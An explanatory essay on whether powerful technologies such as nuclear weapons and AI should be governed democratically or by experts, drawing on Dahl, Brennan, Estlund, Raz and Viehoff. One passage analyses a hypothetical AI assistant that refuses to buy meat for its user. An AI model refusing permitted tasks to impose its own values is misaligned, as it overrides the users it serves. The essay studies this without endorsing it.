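# Democratic control or rule by experts: who should govern powerful technologies, and whether an emergency changes the answer

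## What do democratic control and guardianship mean?

Governments and companies sometimes have to decide whether to build, release or use a technology that could kill millions of people, such as a hydrogen bomb or an AI system able to help someone make a biological weapon. Political theorists give two main answers to the question of who may make such decisions. One is democratic control, in which the people the technology affects make the binding decisions about it as political equals, or leave those decisions to agents they can instruct, question and remove. The other is guardianship, in which a minority said to be specially qualified by knowledge and virtue holds power that the ruled cannot revoke.

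The AI case is plausible. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a team that checks whether each new version could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Logan Graham, who heads the team, told CBS News that the capabilities useful for making a biological weapon are usually the same ones that help make vaccines (*Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). A release therefore brings some medical benefit and some chance of a mass killing, and somebody has to decide whether the benefit is worth the risk. That could be the chief executive, a government scientist, a president, a legislature or a few hundred citizens drawn by lot.

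### The vocabulary

The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave "guardianship" its modern sense. In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) imagines a small group who sincerely accept that everybody's good counts equally, but who ask for exclusive authority over the government on the grounds that they know better than most how to achieve that good. They deny only that ordinary people are competent to govern themselves. Dahl called guardianship the major rival to democratic ideas, and he attributed much of its appeal to the fact that most of us already trust our lives to doctors and pilots.

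In a country of millions, democratic control works mostly through representatives, so citizens don't need to vote on every technical decision. Dahl listed the institutions such a country needs, including elected officials who control policy, free and frequent elections, and a right to speak on politics without fear of severe punishment. Democratic control of a technology is different from easy access to it, since anyone may be free to download a model whose design the public had no part in deciding. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) points out that people in the AI industry often use "democratizing" to mean making a system open and easy to use.

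Technocracy is government by technical experts. A parliament can set up a technocratic agency one year and abolish it the next, so technocrats become guardians only when nobody can dismiss them. Technocrats also need only expertise, while Dahl's guardians need moral understanding and virtue as well.

Epistocracy gives more political power to people judged more knowledgeable, for instance through extra votes or a test for voters. An epistocracy may still hold elections and remove its leaders, but some citizens have less say than others, or none. The philosopher Jason Brennan defends it by arguing that voters' incompetence justifies restricting participation, and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) extends his argument to superintelligent machines. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) contrasts "epistocratic" approaches to choosing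 the values AI systems should follow, in which experts on ethics decide, with "democratic" ones, in which the affected public does. It also warns, in a point that applies well beyond AI, that a procedure can collect the public's views and still be democratic in name only, depending on how those views are turned into a decision.

A ruler or institution is legitimate if it has the right to make binding decisions. Sociologists after Max Weber often use the word descriptively, so that a regime is legitimate if its people believe it to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), many philosophers mean something stronger, because a state can secure obedience without having the right to rule. The dispute between democrats and guardians concerns this stronger sense, and it should not be settled by definition. Jean-Jacques Rousseau tied legitimacy to the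 democratic justification of laws. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz tied it to service. In his view, an authority is normally justified if people better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying its directives than by working things out alone. This gives defenders of expert rule a respectable argument. If a panel of virologists would reliably lead parents to protect their children better than the parents' own judgement would, the panel has at least the beginnings of a claim to authority.

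### How the world works, and what is acceptable

Suppose a town has to set the speed limit on a road past a school. A traffic engineer can estimate how many collisions each limit would lead to, how badly they would injure a child and how much longer the drive to work would take. This is instrumental knowledge, which covers how the world works and which means achieve which ends. The town must also decide how much extra driving time a lower risk to a child is worth. That is a moral judgement, which concerns which ends, risks and trade-offs are acceptable. The engineer may have a view on that, but so do the parents and the bus driver, and the collision figures do not show whose view is best. Dahl wrote that evidence in such choices is "important and necessary, but it is never sufficient". Plato would have objected, because he thought that a few people could come to know the good itself and should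 rule for that reason.

In real decisions, instrumental knowledge and moral judgement are hard to separate. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture given in Chile under military rule, Dahl (1985) used the example of using nuclear weapons first. Whether that could ever be permissible depends heavily on how likely any use is to grow into total war, an empirical question that nobody can answer with much confidence. Whoever supplies the estimate therefore influences the moral judgement. The traffic engineer has a little of the same influence, for example when choosing not to count the children whose parents no longer let them walk.

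### Authority on loan and authority given up

Everyone relies on experts, and democratic control allows for this through delegation, which is a grant of authority that the public or its representatives can limit, review and take back. Dahl quoted the adage that experts should be "on tap, not on top". In the Chilean lecture, he explained that defenders of guardianship would have people alienate their authority rather than delegate some or all of it. "Alienate" here has its legal meaning of transferring property to another owner. The people would have no legal way to take their authority back when they saw fit, and their only recourse would be revolution.

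The difference between delegated authority and guardianship is whether someone outside the arrangement can end it. The amount of power is a poor guide, because a wartime general may hold enormous delegated authority while a guardian may interfere very little.

A right to end it on paper may not be enough, however. Dahl's *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, published the same year and quoted at length by the foreign policy website FPIF, argues that if most citizens do not know enough even to understand the terms on which they could safely delegate a decision, they have lost control of it. Whatever the constitution provides, "the external forms of democracy clothe a de facto regime of guardianship". Read strictly, this standard would count aviation safety regulation as guardianship, since few passengers could say what powers an aircraft inspector should have. A more workable version would require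 somebody answerable to the public, such as a legislative committee with its own advisers, to understand enough to set the terms and to notice when the experts break them.

Dahl started from a public that holds authority and considered how much of it had gone. Ovadya and colleagues measure in the other direction. They start from a "unilateral authority", a body that can decide without meaningful checks within some domain, and grade how much of its power it has handed to a democratic process:

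| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the authority decides alone |
| 1 | Gives advice, which the authority interprets as it wishes |
| 2 | Produces a rule that stands unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure set beforehand |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision within its remit |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions, and starts automatically when a stated condition arises |
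| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes, within a system of checks and balances |

One organisation can sit at different levels for different decisions, which turns out to matter a good deal for presidents.

### A surgeon, a regulator, a president and a founder

Consenting to surgery is a clear case of delegation. Under the American Medical Association's code of ethics (AMA, 2022), a patient with the capacity to decide may accept or refuse any recommended treatment, and may get a second opinion first. The patient cannot revoke consent while under anaesthetic, but that consent covers only a particular operation and ends with it. Dahl stressed that this is a weak model for government because the patient decides for one person, whereas a state enforces its decisions on people who said no.

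A safety regulator for reactors or aircraft holds authority delegated by an elected legislature. The legislature writes the statute, courts can strike down decisions that go beyond it, and a later legislature can change the mandate or cut the budget. The dispute is over the decisions the regulator makes within its mandate. A limit on expected deaths per million looks like a technical matter but contains a moral judgement, which legislators may be glad to leave to the agency. One could see this as a gradual move towards guardianship. One could also reply that the legislature is free to overrule the limit at any time, but that reply holds only if someone in the legislature understands the limit.

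Voters can remove an elected president, so the office's powers over roads or taxes do not make it a guardianship. Whether its power over nuclear weapons does is disputed. Van Buuren writes in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* that every US president since 1945 has had sole legal authority to start a nuclear war. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016) that any authorised use is "essentially an authoritarian decision", even in a democracy. On the other side, voters chose the president knowing that the office carries this power, and Congress could arguably change the law. But delegation almost everywhere else relies on the power to dismiss a decision-maker afterwards, which is of little use after a nuclear launch.

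The founder of an AI company fits the scale worst, because the public never granted the founder's authority, which comes from property and company law. In a television interview in November 2025, the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he also said a few companies should not be making these decisions and called for regulation, so he was hardly claiming a guardian's right to rule.

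The argument that a founder governs nobody, since customers can leave and legislatures can step in, suits ordinary products better than those whose accidents would affect people who never bought them. Another defence is that the company decides carefully and openly. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), a critique of the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have, grants both points but denies that they amount to democratic authorisation: "Seriousness is not a substitute for legitimacy". On the scale of Ovadya and colleagues, a founder who answers to nobody is at level 0, and one who consults the public but keeps the final say is at level 1.

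### From Plato to the atomic bomb

Plato gave guardianship its classic form in the *Republic*, in the fourth century BC. His philosophers become kings because they understand justice and the common good, though Dahl noted that some scholars read the book as ironic, meant to show that such rule is impossible. Confucius had held a similar view in China about a century earlier, and it became deeply established there and in neighbouring countries. Lenin appealed to a different kind of knowledge. His vanguard party claimed to know the laws of history and based its right to rule on that claim. Dahl placed all three in one tradition. He added that the brutal and inept regimes that have used guardianship as an excuse do not refute it, since democratic ideas would also fail such a harsh test.

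Dahl was already writing about nuclear technology in *Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process* (1953), which introduced a collection of essays published amid reports of a Soviet hydrogen bomb test. In excerpts that Krepon reprints in Arms Control Wonk, Dahl called it scarcely debatable that democratic processes were not working effectively for atomic energy. He thought this was partly ordinary, because a fairly small number of people determine most policy in the systems that Westerners call democratic. But secrecy made the problem much worse, in his view, by letting a few people make decisions that affected more people than any old-fashioned authoritarian probably ever had.

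Yet Dahl did not expect openness to solve the problem, because the choices themselves seemed to "defy wide popular understanding and control". If officials know better only because they have hidden the facts, a government can remove their advantage by declassifying its files, but the subject will still be difficult. In 1953 he left open whether elite control was a passing adjustment by a healthy democracy, or whether atomic energy belonged to a growing class of problems for which traditional theories of democracy had "no rational answer".

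Thirty-two years later, the adjustment had not ended. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl wrote that Americans had "turned over to a small group of people decisions of incalculable importance" (quoted by FPIF), and he doubted that they could regain a control they had never had. He now called this guardianship and argued against it, citing the limits of the guardians' knowledge and what power does to those who hold it. *Democracy and its critics* (Dahl, 1989) gives one chapter to the idea and another to the critique. FPIF criticizes Dahl for treating the bomb as something to which society must adjust. A society could instead refuse to keep a technology that it cannot govern democratically.

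The debate has most recently extended to machines. Dahl doubted that any human group could meet the requirements for guardians, but a superintelligent system might appear to meet the ones about knowledge. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* uses that possibility to examine whether his critique depends on human failings or on something in the nature of governing.

### "We know better" and "there is no time"

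People who want a few experts to control a dangerous technology rely on two different claims, often together. One is about competence ("we know better") and the other is about urgency ("there is no time"). Liberty Fund's *Legitimacy, Popular Sovereignty, and Competing Justifications for Political Order* separates them in a list of the justifications that authoritarian regimes offer. "Tutelary elite legitimacy" is claimed for classes of people who are supposedly better at ruling, and "emergency guardianship legitimacy" for rulers who protect the nation from an extraordinary threat.

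Medical ethics treats claims based on expertise differently from claims based on emergency. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the surgeon knows far more than the patient. If a patient arrives unconscious, with no relative to consult and no written instructions, a doctor may begin urgent treatment without consent. The doctor should then inform the patient as soon as possible and obtain consent for any continuing treatment. Urgency and the patient's inability to answer justify the exception, and it ends when the patient can answer.

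The argument that guardians should rule because they know better than the public applies for as long as the gap in knowledge lasts, whether or not there is a crisis. The argument that there is no time for a public decision would apply even if the public were as wise as its rulers, but only until the danger passes. Urgency also gives little guidance on who should act, since the person able to act fastest may not be the wisest.

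In practice people move from one claim to the other. Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk, argued that the worst nuclear crises leave too little time for democratic process, then said that what matters most in them is the wisdom and temperament of one person. The shortage of time may be real, but it does not show that the person will be wise, which Krepon himself said nobody can take for granted. Likewise, an argument that AI developers should set the rules because legislatures are slow needs evidence that the legislature cannot act in time, and separate evidence that the developers would judge well.

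## Does superior knowledge give anyone a right to rule?

In Book VI of the *Republic*, Plato uses a story about a ship to argue that those with knowledge should rule. The shipowner is bigger and stronger than everyone else aboard, but slightly deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of seafaring. The sailors quarrel over who should steer. None of them has studied navigation, and they are ready to cut to pieces anyone who says it can be taught. They drug the owner, take over the ship and feast on its stores. They praise whoever helped them take control as a fine seaman, and they call the real navigator, who has to study the seasons, the stars and the winds, a useless stargazer.

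In Plato's ship analogy, readers usually take the owner to stand for the people and the sailors for rival politicians. Seizing the helm takes a different skill from steering, and Plato thought popular politics rewarded only skill at seizing it. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) defends democracy but admits that the idea "is not naturally plausible". When a patient's life is at stake, he asks, "what could be stupider than holding a vote?"

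Dangerous technologies strengthen the case for guardianship. Dahl thought that probably no other field of policy supported it as well as nuclear weapons did, because few are so complex and none could harm so many people. Its defenders need only argue that weapons scientists and officers have enough knowledge and virtue by human standards, or that a state could find and train others who do.

### The right to a competent decision

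Plato began with the person fit to rule, whereas Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, begins with the people who have to live with rulers' decisions. He imagines three juries. The first ignores the evidence and convicts, the second convicts because of a bizarre conspiracy theory, and the third convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that nobody should go to prison on such a verdict, even if it happens to be correct, and even if the same jurors decided all their other cases well.

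Brennan derives his competence principle from this, which holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through a decision made by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body, or made in an incompetent or unreasonable way. The principle concerns how people decide, so a lucky guess does not satisfy it. Brennan gives the example of a doctor who chooses a drug by having a witchdoctor read the letters in a bowl of alphabet soup. The doctor has wronged the patient even if the letters spell out the right drug.

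Brennan applies the principle to police officers, judges and ministers because governments impose their decisions by force, often with stakes as high as those in a criminal trial. He then applies it to voters. If most of them pick a candidate at random, or reject one for being black, they impose a ruler on children, resident foreigners and the minority who voted with care. A vote is therefore a small share of power over other people, unlike the freedom to choose one's own religion or job. In an electorate of *n* people, each voter holds 1/*n* of that power, and Brennan thinks anyone may reasonably ask why a particular neighbour should have it.

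Brennan argues that the tiny effect of a single vote is part of the trouble, because it gives voters little reason to spend time studying the issues. In a referendum on whether to permit risky research on viruses, for example, each careless voter makes hardly any difference, but together they may expose everybody to a danger that nobody can opt out of.

In 2011, Brennan proposed requiring voters to pass an exam on basic social science and the candidates. He would let even a three-year-old prodigy vote if the child passed. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he also considered weighted voting and an expert veto. John Stuart Mill had proposed weighted voting in the nineteenth century, with extra votes for the better educated. Under the expert veto, an elected legislature makes the laws, and a council whose members have passed a demanding test can strike them down but cannot pass any of its own.

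The veto looks the most modest of these proposals, and it suits a dangerous technology best, because the council could stop a reckless project but could not start one. But a council that blocked a vaccine or a power station would be choosing one set of deaths over another, and the public would have given it no more authority to do so than to order the project built.

### Dahl's answer to the guardians

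Dahl replied to Plato that a guardian would need moral judgement, instrumental knowledge and virtue, by which Dahl meant the capacity and the will to pursue the public good. Having a great deal of one does not make up for lacking another. For example, a brilliant missile engineer may not know when it is permissible to kill, and a deeply moral person may not know what a missile will hit.

Plato's navigator knows how to reach a port, but that knowledge doesn't settle which port the ship should go to. Nuclear strategy involves many such choices. One is whether it is permissible to prevent a war by threatening one that it would be monstrous to fight. Another is whether a country whose cities have already been destroyed should destroy the enemy's in return, when doing so can save nobody. The American Catholic bishops said in a 1983 pastoral letter that it should not. Dahl also raised the question,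 almost taboo among strategists, of when surrender would be better than fighting on. He saw no reason to think that the few people who made American nuclear policy were especially good at answering such questions, and he suspected that their training might even dull their moral sense.

A defender of guardianship can agree with all of this and reply that the country has the wrong guardians, and should train people in ethics as well as engineering. Dahl doubted that anyone could learn enough, because becoming an expert means specialising, and a specialist is necessarily ignorant of most other subjects. He also knew of no science that unites moral and instrumental understanding. He proposed a test for philosophers or social scientists who believe that theirs does. They would set out their policies in a dozen fields, specialists in each field would examine the answers, and the rest of us would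 judge how they did.

Few people would know enough to rule alone as a philosopher-king, but a council of twelve specialists might do better. The council would still have to decide how much money or liberty to give up for safety, and no member's speciality would be enough to settle that. The case against a council therefore depends mostly on the claim that specialist knowledge is not enough for moral judgement, and much less on how narrow each expert's knowledge is.

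Dahl also worried about instrumental knowledge itself, because technical forecasts often rest on assumptions that are not technical, such as how far to trust complicated systems to work as planned. Ordinary people tend to believe in Murphy's law, that whatever can go wrong probably will. Dahl thought experience supported this about as well as it supports many generalisations in social science, though it is not a scientific law. He cited blunders in American nuclear policy that a believer in Murphy's law might have avoided.

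### Two gambles

Dahl's most original argument is about risk. Important policies have uncertain results and usually trade one good thing against another, but older defences of guardianship often assumed that the wise could know what was best with near certainty.

Dahl asked his audience to imagine two nuclear strategies. The first has a substantial chance of avoiding war indefinitely, but if war came, it would kill virtually every American. The second has a much smaller chance of avoiding war, but the war would kill perhaps a quarter of the population. Dahl gave no probabilities, so the ones below are invented, for an imaginary country of 240 million people.

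| | Chance of war | Share of people killed if war comes | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 5% | 100% | 0.05 × 240 million = 12 million |
| Strategy B | 20% | 25% | 0.20 × 60 million = 12 million |

Both strategies have the same expected number of deaths. If the deaths in strategy B fall at random, each citizen's own risk of dying is also the same, because a quarter of 20% is 5%, so self-interest does not favor either strategy. Someone who thinks the country's survival matters over and above the number of people killed will choose B, since it always leaves at least 180 million survivors. Someone who most wants to avoid nuclear war will choose A, which gives a 95% chance of peace, compared with 80% for B. These two people can agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about what to do.

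Better information would help only someone who already had a view about what mattered. Suppose a new study lowers the chance of war under A from 5% to 4%. Expected deaths fall to 9.6 million, and anyone who cares only about that number should now choose A, but a person who gives extra weight to national survival may still prefer B. In practice, the specialists could not supply such precise figures. Dahl pointed out that people can often only guess at the probabilities within a very vague range. If the chance of war under A could be anything from 1% to 15%, expected deaths could be anything from 2.4 million to 36 million, and the choice would also depend on one's attitude to uncertainty.

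Dahl concluded that such problems do not and cannot have expert answers. The example shows only that knowing physics or military strategy does not settle the choice. A philosopher who had spent years on how to compare extinction with smaller disasters might still have a better answer than most voters.

He also used an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A strain of flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 of them. Another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The expected number saved is 200 in both cases, and most people choose the certain 200. The psychologists then described the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people will die, and under the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 will. With this wording,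 most people prefer the second programme.

Sophisticated respondents switched about as often as naive ones, which undermines the idea that a trained elite would at least be consistent. Training could still help, since anyone can learn to restate a problem both ways before deciding, and a government department could make this a rule. One puzzle also can't settle whether experts are generally more accurate than crowds.

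### Who removes a bad guardian?

Even guardians who knew enough might not use their knowledge for the public good. Dahl relied on Lord Acton's saying that power tends to corrupt, and on Mill's view that people are safe from harm by others only as far as they can protect themselves. He called these practical judgements rather than laws, and thought that twentieth-century authoritarian regimes supported them. Many of these regimes had claimed to be the only true guardians of the common good. Their rulers became corrupt, and they also made terrible mistakes because subordinates distorted the information that reached them and nobody could check their eccentricities.

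According to Dahl, no regime had found a satisfactory way to identify, recruit and train guardians, or to remove the ones who turned out badly. Removal is especially awkward for the theory. If the public can dismiss a guardian for poor judgement, the public has the last word, and the arrangement is a form of delegation. If only other guardians can do so, everything depends on those guardians' judgement and virtue, which an outsider would want to check.

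Dahl therefore advised choosing the system whose failures are least bad. He said an imperfect democracy is a misfortune for its people, but an imperfect authoritarian regime is an abomination. He also thought democracy was the better system at its best, because everyone shares in making the laws and a people can learn from its errors. The argument about learning from errors is weaker for a technology whose first serious accident could kill millions.

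Much of this does not apply to Brennan's epistocracy, which would keep elections and let anyone who failed the exam study and try again. But although Mill himself favored weighted votes, his point about self-protection does apply, because people who failed the exam would have to rely on those who passed to look after their interests.

### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund says that even if Dahl was wrong and some people do know best what the government should do, it does not follow that they have a right to rule. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a Cato Unbound exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he considers the argument that economists should get more votes because they know best. He compares it to someone who says, "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule." He replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

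Deriving a right to rule from superior knowledge requires a principle such as "whoever knows best may make the laws and enforce them". Estlund tests this principle on religion. If it were true, people could find out whether Catholics had a right to rule everybody else just by finding out whether Catholicism was correct. Few non-Catholics would accept that, and the argument is no better when it is made for economists. The comparison with doctors doesn't support the principle either because, as Estlund notes, a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government.

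Estlund replaces it with the principle that a justification for political power must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. People who are crazy or vicious, such as those who believe that their race should rule over others, do not count as qualified, but many people who are reasonable but mistaken do. Even if the pope has "a pipeline to God's will", a government may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because an atheist can reasonably doubt it. Estlund conjectures that no division of citizens into those who know and those who don't would pass this test.

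In his exchange with Caplan, Estlund argued that education doesn't give anyone a right to rule, because educated people might share a bias that distorts their moral vision and outweighs the benefit of their education. Caplan had controlled for race, class, gender and religion in his research. Estlund replied that people now know to check for those factors, but there may be others nobody has thought of. His argument requires only that a reasonable citizen could suspect such a bias, not that it exists.

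Estlund still wants knowledge to count under this test. If fairness were all that mattered, he argues, a government could replace elections with coin flips, which are cheaper and give everyone an equal chance. People object to this because they expect voters' opinions to contain some intelligence. He compares democracy to trial by jury. A jailer must not free a convict just because the jailer thinks the verdict was wrong, but the jailer would have no such duty if juries did not tend to get cases right. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind in a similar way because they come from a procedure that does better than chance and better than any other procedure that all qualified points of view can accept. Citizens have not agreed to this procedure, but he argues that refusing would be wrong, and that this is enough to give it authority.

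Estlund and Brennan both use juries as an example, but Estlund considers a jury that tried to reach the right verdict and may have failed, while Brennan considers one that did not try.

Caplan replied in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us", and that the test of general acceptability comes close to a circular defence of democracy. The charge of circularity would be fair if Estlund had defined "qualified" views so that only democracy could pass the test. Estlund admits that the definition needs more work, and until someone does that work, it is hard to say whether the charge is fair.

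*Estlund on Epistocracy*, a review of Estlund's book, argues that his test does not block every form of epistocracy. It argues instead that greater expertise need not bring greater authority because the options open to a government may depend on who is choosing. For example, a town might resist any reactor that a national agency imposed but accept a well-designed one if the residents could decide for themselves. The residents might pick only the second-best design and still end up better off than if the agency had made the best choice open to it.

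### Brennan's answers

Brennan denies that he commits the fallacy of inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge. He claims that ignorance or moral unreasonableness disqualifies people from ruling over others, which leaves open who should rule, if anyone should.

This difference is real in logic but smaller in practice. Suppose an exam excludes 40 of 100 voters. Each of the remaining 60 then holds a sixtieth of the power instead of a hundredth, and the 40 must obey laws they had no say in, so they could put Estlund's question to the 60.

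Brennan also accepts, for the sake of argument, that an exam would fail the test of acceptability. Reasonable people would disagree about what to include in it, and its results would sometimes be wrong. A woman who knows nothing about the candidates but follows the advice of a clever, well-informed sister may vote well but fail the exam. Estlund makes the related point that parents do badly on questionnaires about raising children but may still make good decisions for their own.

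Brennan replies that democracies already accept a rule of this kind. A minimum voting age excludes some competent seventeen-year-olds while allowing a former Ku Klux Klan leader to vote. He considers this unjust, but not horribly so. He thinks a good exam would be about as unjust as a voting age, while universal suffrage is about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries. If those are the choices, he thinks we should prefer the exam, though he never claims that it would be fully just.

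The comparison with a voting age is incomplete, because every seventeen-year-old who lives another year gets the vote, whereas some adults might fail an exam all their lives. Brennan says that almost anyone willing to make the effort could pass. He concedes that disadvantaged minorities might fail more often, but compares the exam to the rule that surgeons need a medical degree. If a group has had worse schools, he argues, the injustice lies in the schools. But people who failed his exam, unlike people without medical degrees, could not vote for better schools.

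He admits that the party in power could use the exam to exclude its opponents, and that the countries that most need a good exam may be the least able to run one honestly. He therefore suggests a small trial first, in a relatively uncorrupt American state such as New Hampshire. This is sensible advice for an electoral reform, but it offers much less support for giving an unproven body of experts the final say over a technology that could do irreversible harm.

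### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's view is harder for democrats to answer than Plato's because it requires authority to serve the people who obey it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something (a doctor's diagnosis), from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act (a speed limit). In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's.

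His answer, that obedience can help people follow their own reasons, works only if they let the directive replace their own weighing of those reasons. A driver who treats a limit of 55 miles per hour as one consideration among many, and works out the ideal speed at every bend, gets little benefit from the limit. Neither do the other drivers, who can no longer predict what the car will do.

Fabienne Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, gives the example of a flight attendant directing an evacuation. The passengers should do as the attendant says, even though they never voted on it. Peter argues that a panicking attendant who shouted random instructions would have no such authority, even if the instructions happened to work. On her reading, a legitimate authority in Raz's sense must have relevant knowledge or be ready to defer to people who have it.

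The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that this confuses authority with good advice. You might do best by following a financial expert's every instruction on saving for retirement, but the expert still has no right to your obedience. Raz conceded that expertise is not enough by itself, but it can contribute to authority when combined with something else, such as a need for many people to coordinate. This explains how the flight attendant differs from the adviser, since passengers following different plans would block the aisles.

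Raz's theory therefore offers guardians less than it first seems to. It also gives an authority power over only some people and only some subjects, whereas a guardian wants to rule everybody on every question that matters. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), for example, Raz remarked that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs.

The theory poses a problem for democrats too. David Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, objects that it cannot explain why democratic decisions are more likely to be sound than others or, therefore, why they should bind anyone merely because they are democratic. If authority depends on service, a parliament that serves people badly has a weak claim to their obedience, even if they elected it fairly.

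Peter thinks expertise can in principle be a basis for political authority, but that political questions are often so complex that people have good reason to contest any claim to it. In those cases, authority has to come from procedures through which people can hold one another to account.

### Finding the right expert

Daniel Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, uses the idea of service to argue against rule by experts. He accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know those answers better than others, and he does not rely on Estlund's test of acceptability. He argues that citizens cannot benefit from an expert's guidance unless they can identify the expert.

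Suppose, with invented figures, that a citizen judges a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time and a true expert does so 90% of the time. Several people claim to be experts, and the false ones are always wrong. If the citizen picks the true expert with probability *p*, following the chosen expert gives the right answer with probability 0.9*p*. That beats the citizen's own 60% only if *p* is above two-thirds, so the citizen would have to be better at recognising experts than at answering the original question. The threshold depends on how often the false experts are right. If they were right 30% of the time, it would fall to one-half.

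For many skills the condition is easy to meet. You don't need to know how to make shoes to tell whether a pair fits. Viehoff would also grant authority to a doctor on a plane who tells another passenger how to resuscitate someone having a heart attack, because the passenger already has a duty to help and the doctor knows how to do it.

Political rulers decide what people must do all things considered, and that takes moral expertise. One can check a doctor's record by counting the patients who recovered, but checking someone's record on moral questions takes the same moral judgement that needed help. Citizens of a diverse society would therefore pick different experts. A devout Catholic and a secular utilitarian might each find a wise adviser, but not the same one, and a political authority has to bind most of the population. General qualities such as fairness or lack of bias don't settle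 who the experts are, because too many people have them.

Viehoff expects a custom of obeying experts to decay if citizens don't know why it works. A society might obey the graduates of a certain academy, which happens to produce wise rulers, and benefit as young children do from obeying their parents simply because they are their parents. But once graduates hold power, ambitious people will want the qualification without the wisdom. Citizens who never knew why the custom worked won't notice when it stops working, and the rulers will have little reason to tell them.

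Viehoff acknowledges that the argument depends on an empirical claim about moral disagreement. It would be weaker in a society whose members shared a moral outlook, and it is weaker for narrow technical decisions. If citizens have democratically imposed on themselves a duty to limit the spread of an infectious disease, and obeying the government's chief scientist is the best way to fulfil it, he allows that the scientist may have authority over how they pursue the goal they have already chosen.

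He also distinguishes obeying people because they are experts from choosing experts for an office that has authority for some other reason, such as a fair election. He says experts do not deserve the office, and that if they deserve recognition, a Nobel Prize or a framed note of congratulations would do. But voters may still prefer a competent candidate, and if they choose well, everyone benefits, including people who couldn't have identified the competent candidate themselves. This allows for expert regulators or an independent central bank, provided their authority does not come from their expertise alone.

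Finding the expert would still be hard even if a superintelligent machine existed. Everyone could see that it outperformed all humans at proofs and forecasts, but they could not check its moral judgements in the same way. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* adds that Raz's account needs people who can assess an authority's record, and it is doubtful that they could do so when the ruler's abilities far exceed theirs. It also cites the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone *could* interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that never happens. On this view, even a perfectly benevolent machine would dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions, so Dahl's critique does not depend entirely on human weakness.

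### Do democratic procedures need justifying too?

The same dispute has arisen over AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as they should. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* separates the technical problem of building rules of conduct into a system from the problem of deciding what the rules should be. Two popular training methods leave open who decides. Training a model on many people's judgements of its answers sounds more democratic than training it on a written list of principles, but experts could supply the judgements and the public could write the principles.

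The paper starts from uncertainty about which rules are right. If people knew for certain, they could justify imposing those rules by showing that the rules were right. But reasonable people disagree about the rules, and even about whether there are any correct ones, so this justification is unavailable. Supporters of democratic alignment hope that giving everyone affected a say will provide a political justification instead.

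Their most promising argument, according to the paper, is that an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat coerces its user by imposing somebody else's values. This supports democracy only if the refusal is coercive, the coercion is unjustified, a democratic decision would justify it, and experts could not prevent or justify it in some other way. Each step is open to challenge. If the user can easily switch to another assistant or walk to a butcher, the refusal is no more coercive than a vegan shop's decision not to sell steak. If the assistant has become the only practical way to buy food, the refusal may well be coercive. Experts could therefore avoid the objection by ensuring that several differently aligned systems are available. This remedy works for shopping, but it would do little for someone harmed by a weapon that a stranger had built with a more permissive system.

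Experts might also have a way to handle moral uncertainty. One proposal is to "maximise expected choiceworthiness" by scoring each action under every moral view, weighting each score by how likely that view is to be correct, and adding up the results. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 70% chance that buying meat is harmless and worth +1, and a 30% chance that it is a grave wrong worth −10. The total is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, so the assistant should refuse, even though the purchase is probably harmless. If the chance of a grave wrong were 5%, the total would be 0.95 − 0.5 = +0.45, and the assistant should buy the meat. The calculation is easy, but somebody has to choose the numbers, and reasonable people would disagree about those just as they disagree about meat.

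Defenders of democracy have a similar problem. Any vote or public discussion needs rules about who takes part, how much each person's vote counts and how a result emerges. These rules contain moral assumptions, such as that everyone should have an equal vote, and some of the people affected might reasonably reject them. The paper calls this a bootstrapping problem, because a procedure cannot justify its results if nothing justifies the procedure. Voting on the voting rules doesn't solve it, because that vote needs rules too. The paper also warns that people who disagree deeply may agree on too little to produce a usable system. Somebody would then have to add further rules, which could bring the coercion back.

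Brennan suggests that his own complaint about incompetent voters may be a qualified objection to democracy, in which case universal suffrage also fails Estlund's test. If he is right, we cannot choose between democracy and rule by experts by pointing out that some reasonable person objects, because that is true of both. We then have to compare the objections, and ask who would be harmed by a mistake and whether they could do anything about it. On that comparison, people who are outvoted are better off than people who never had a vote, since they can try again.

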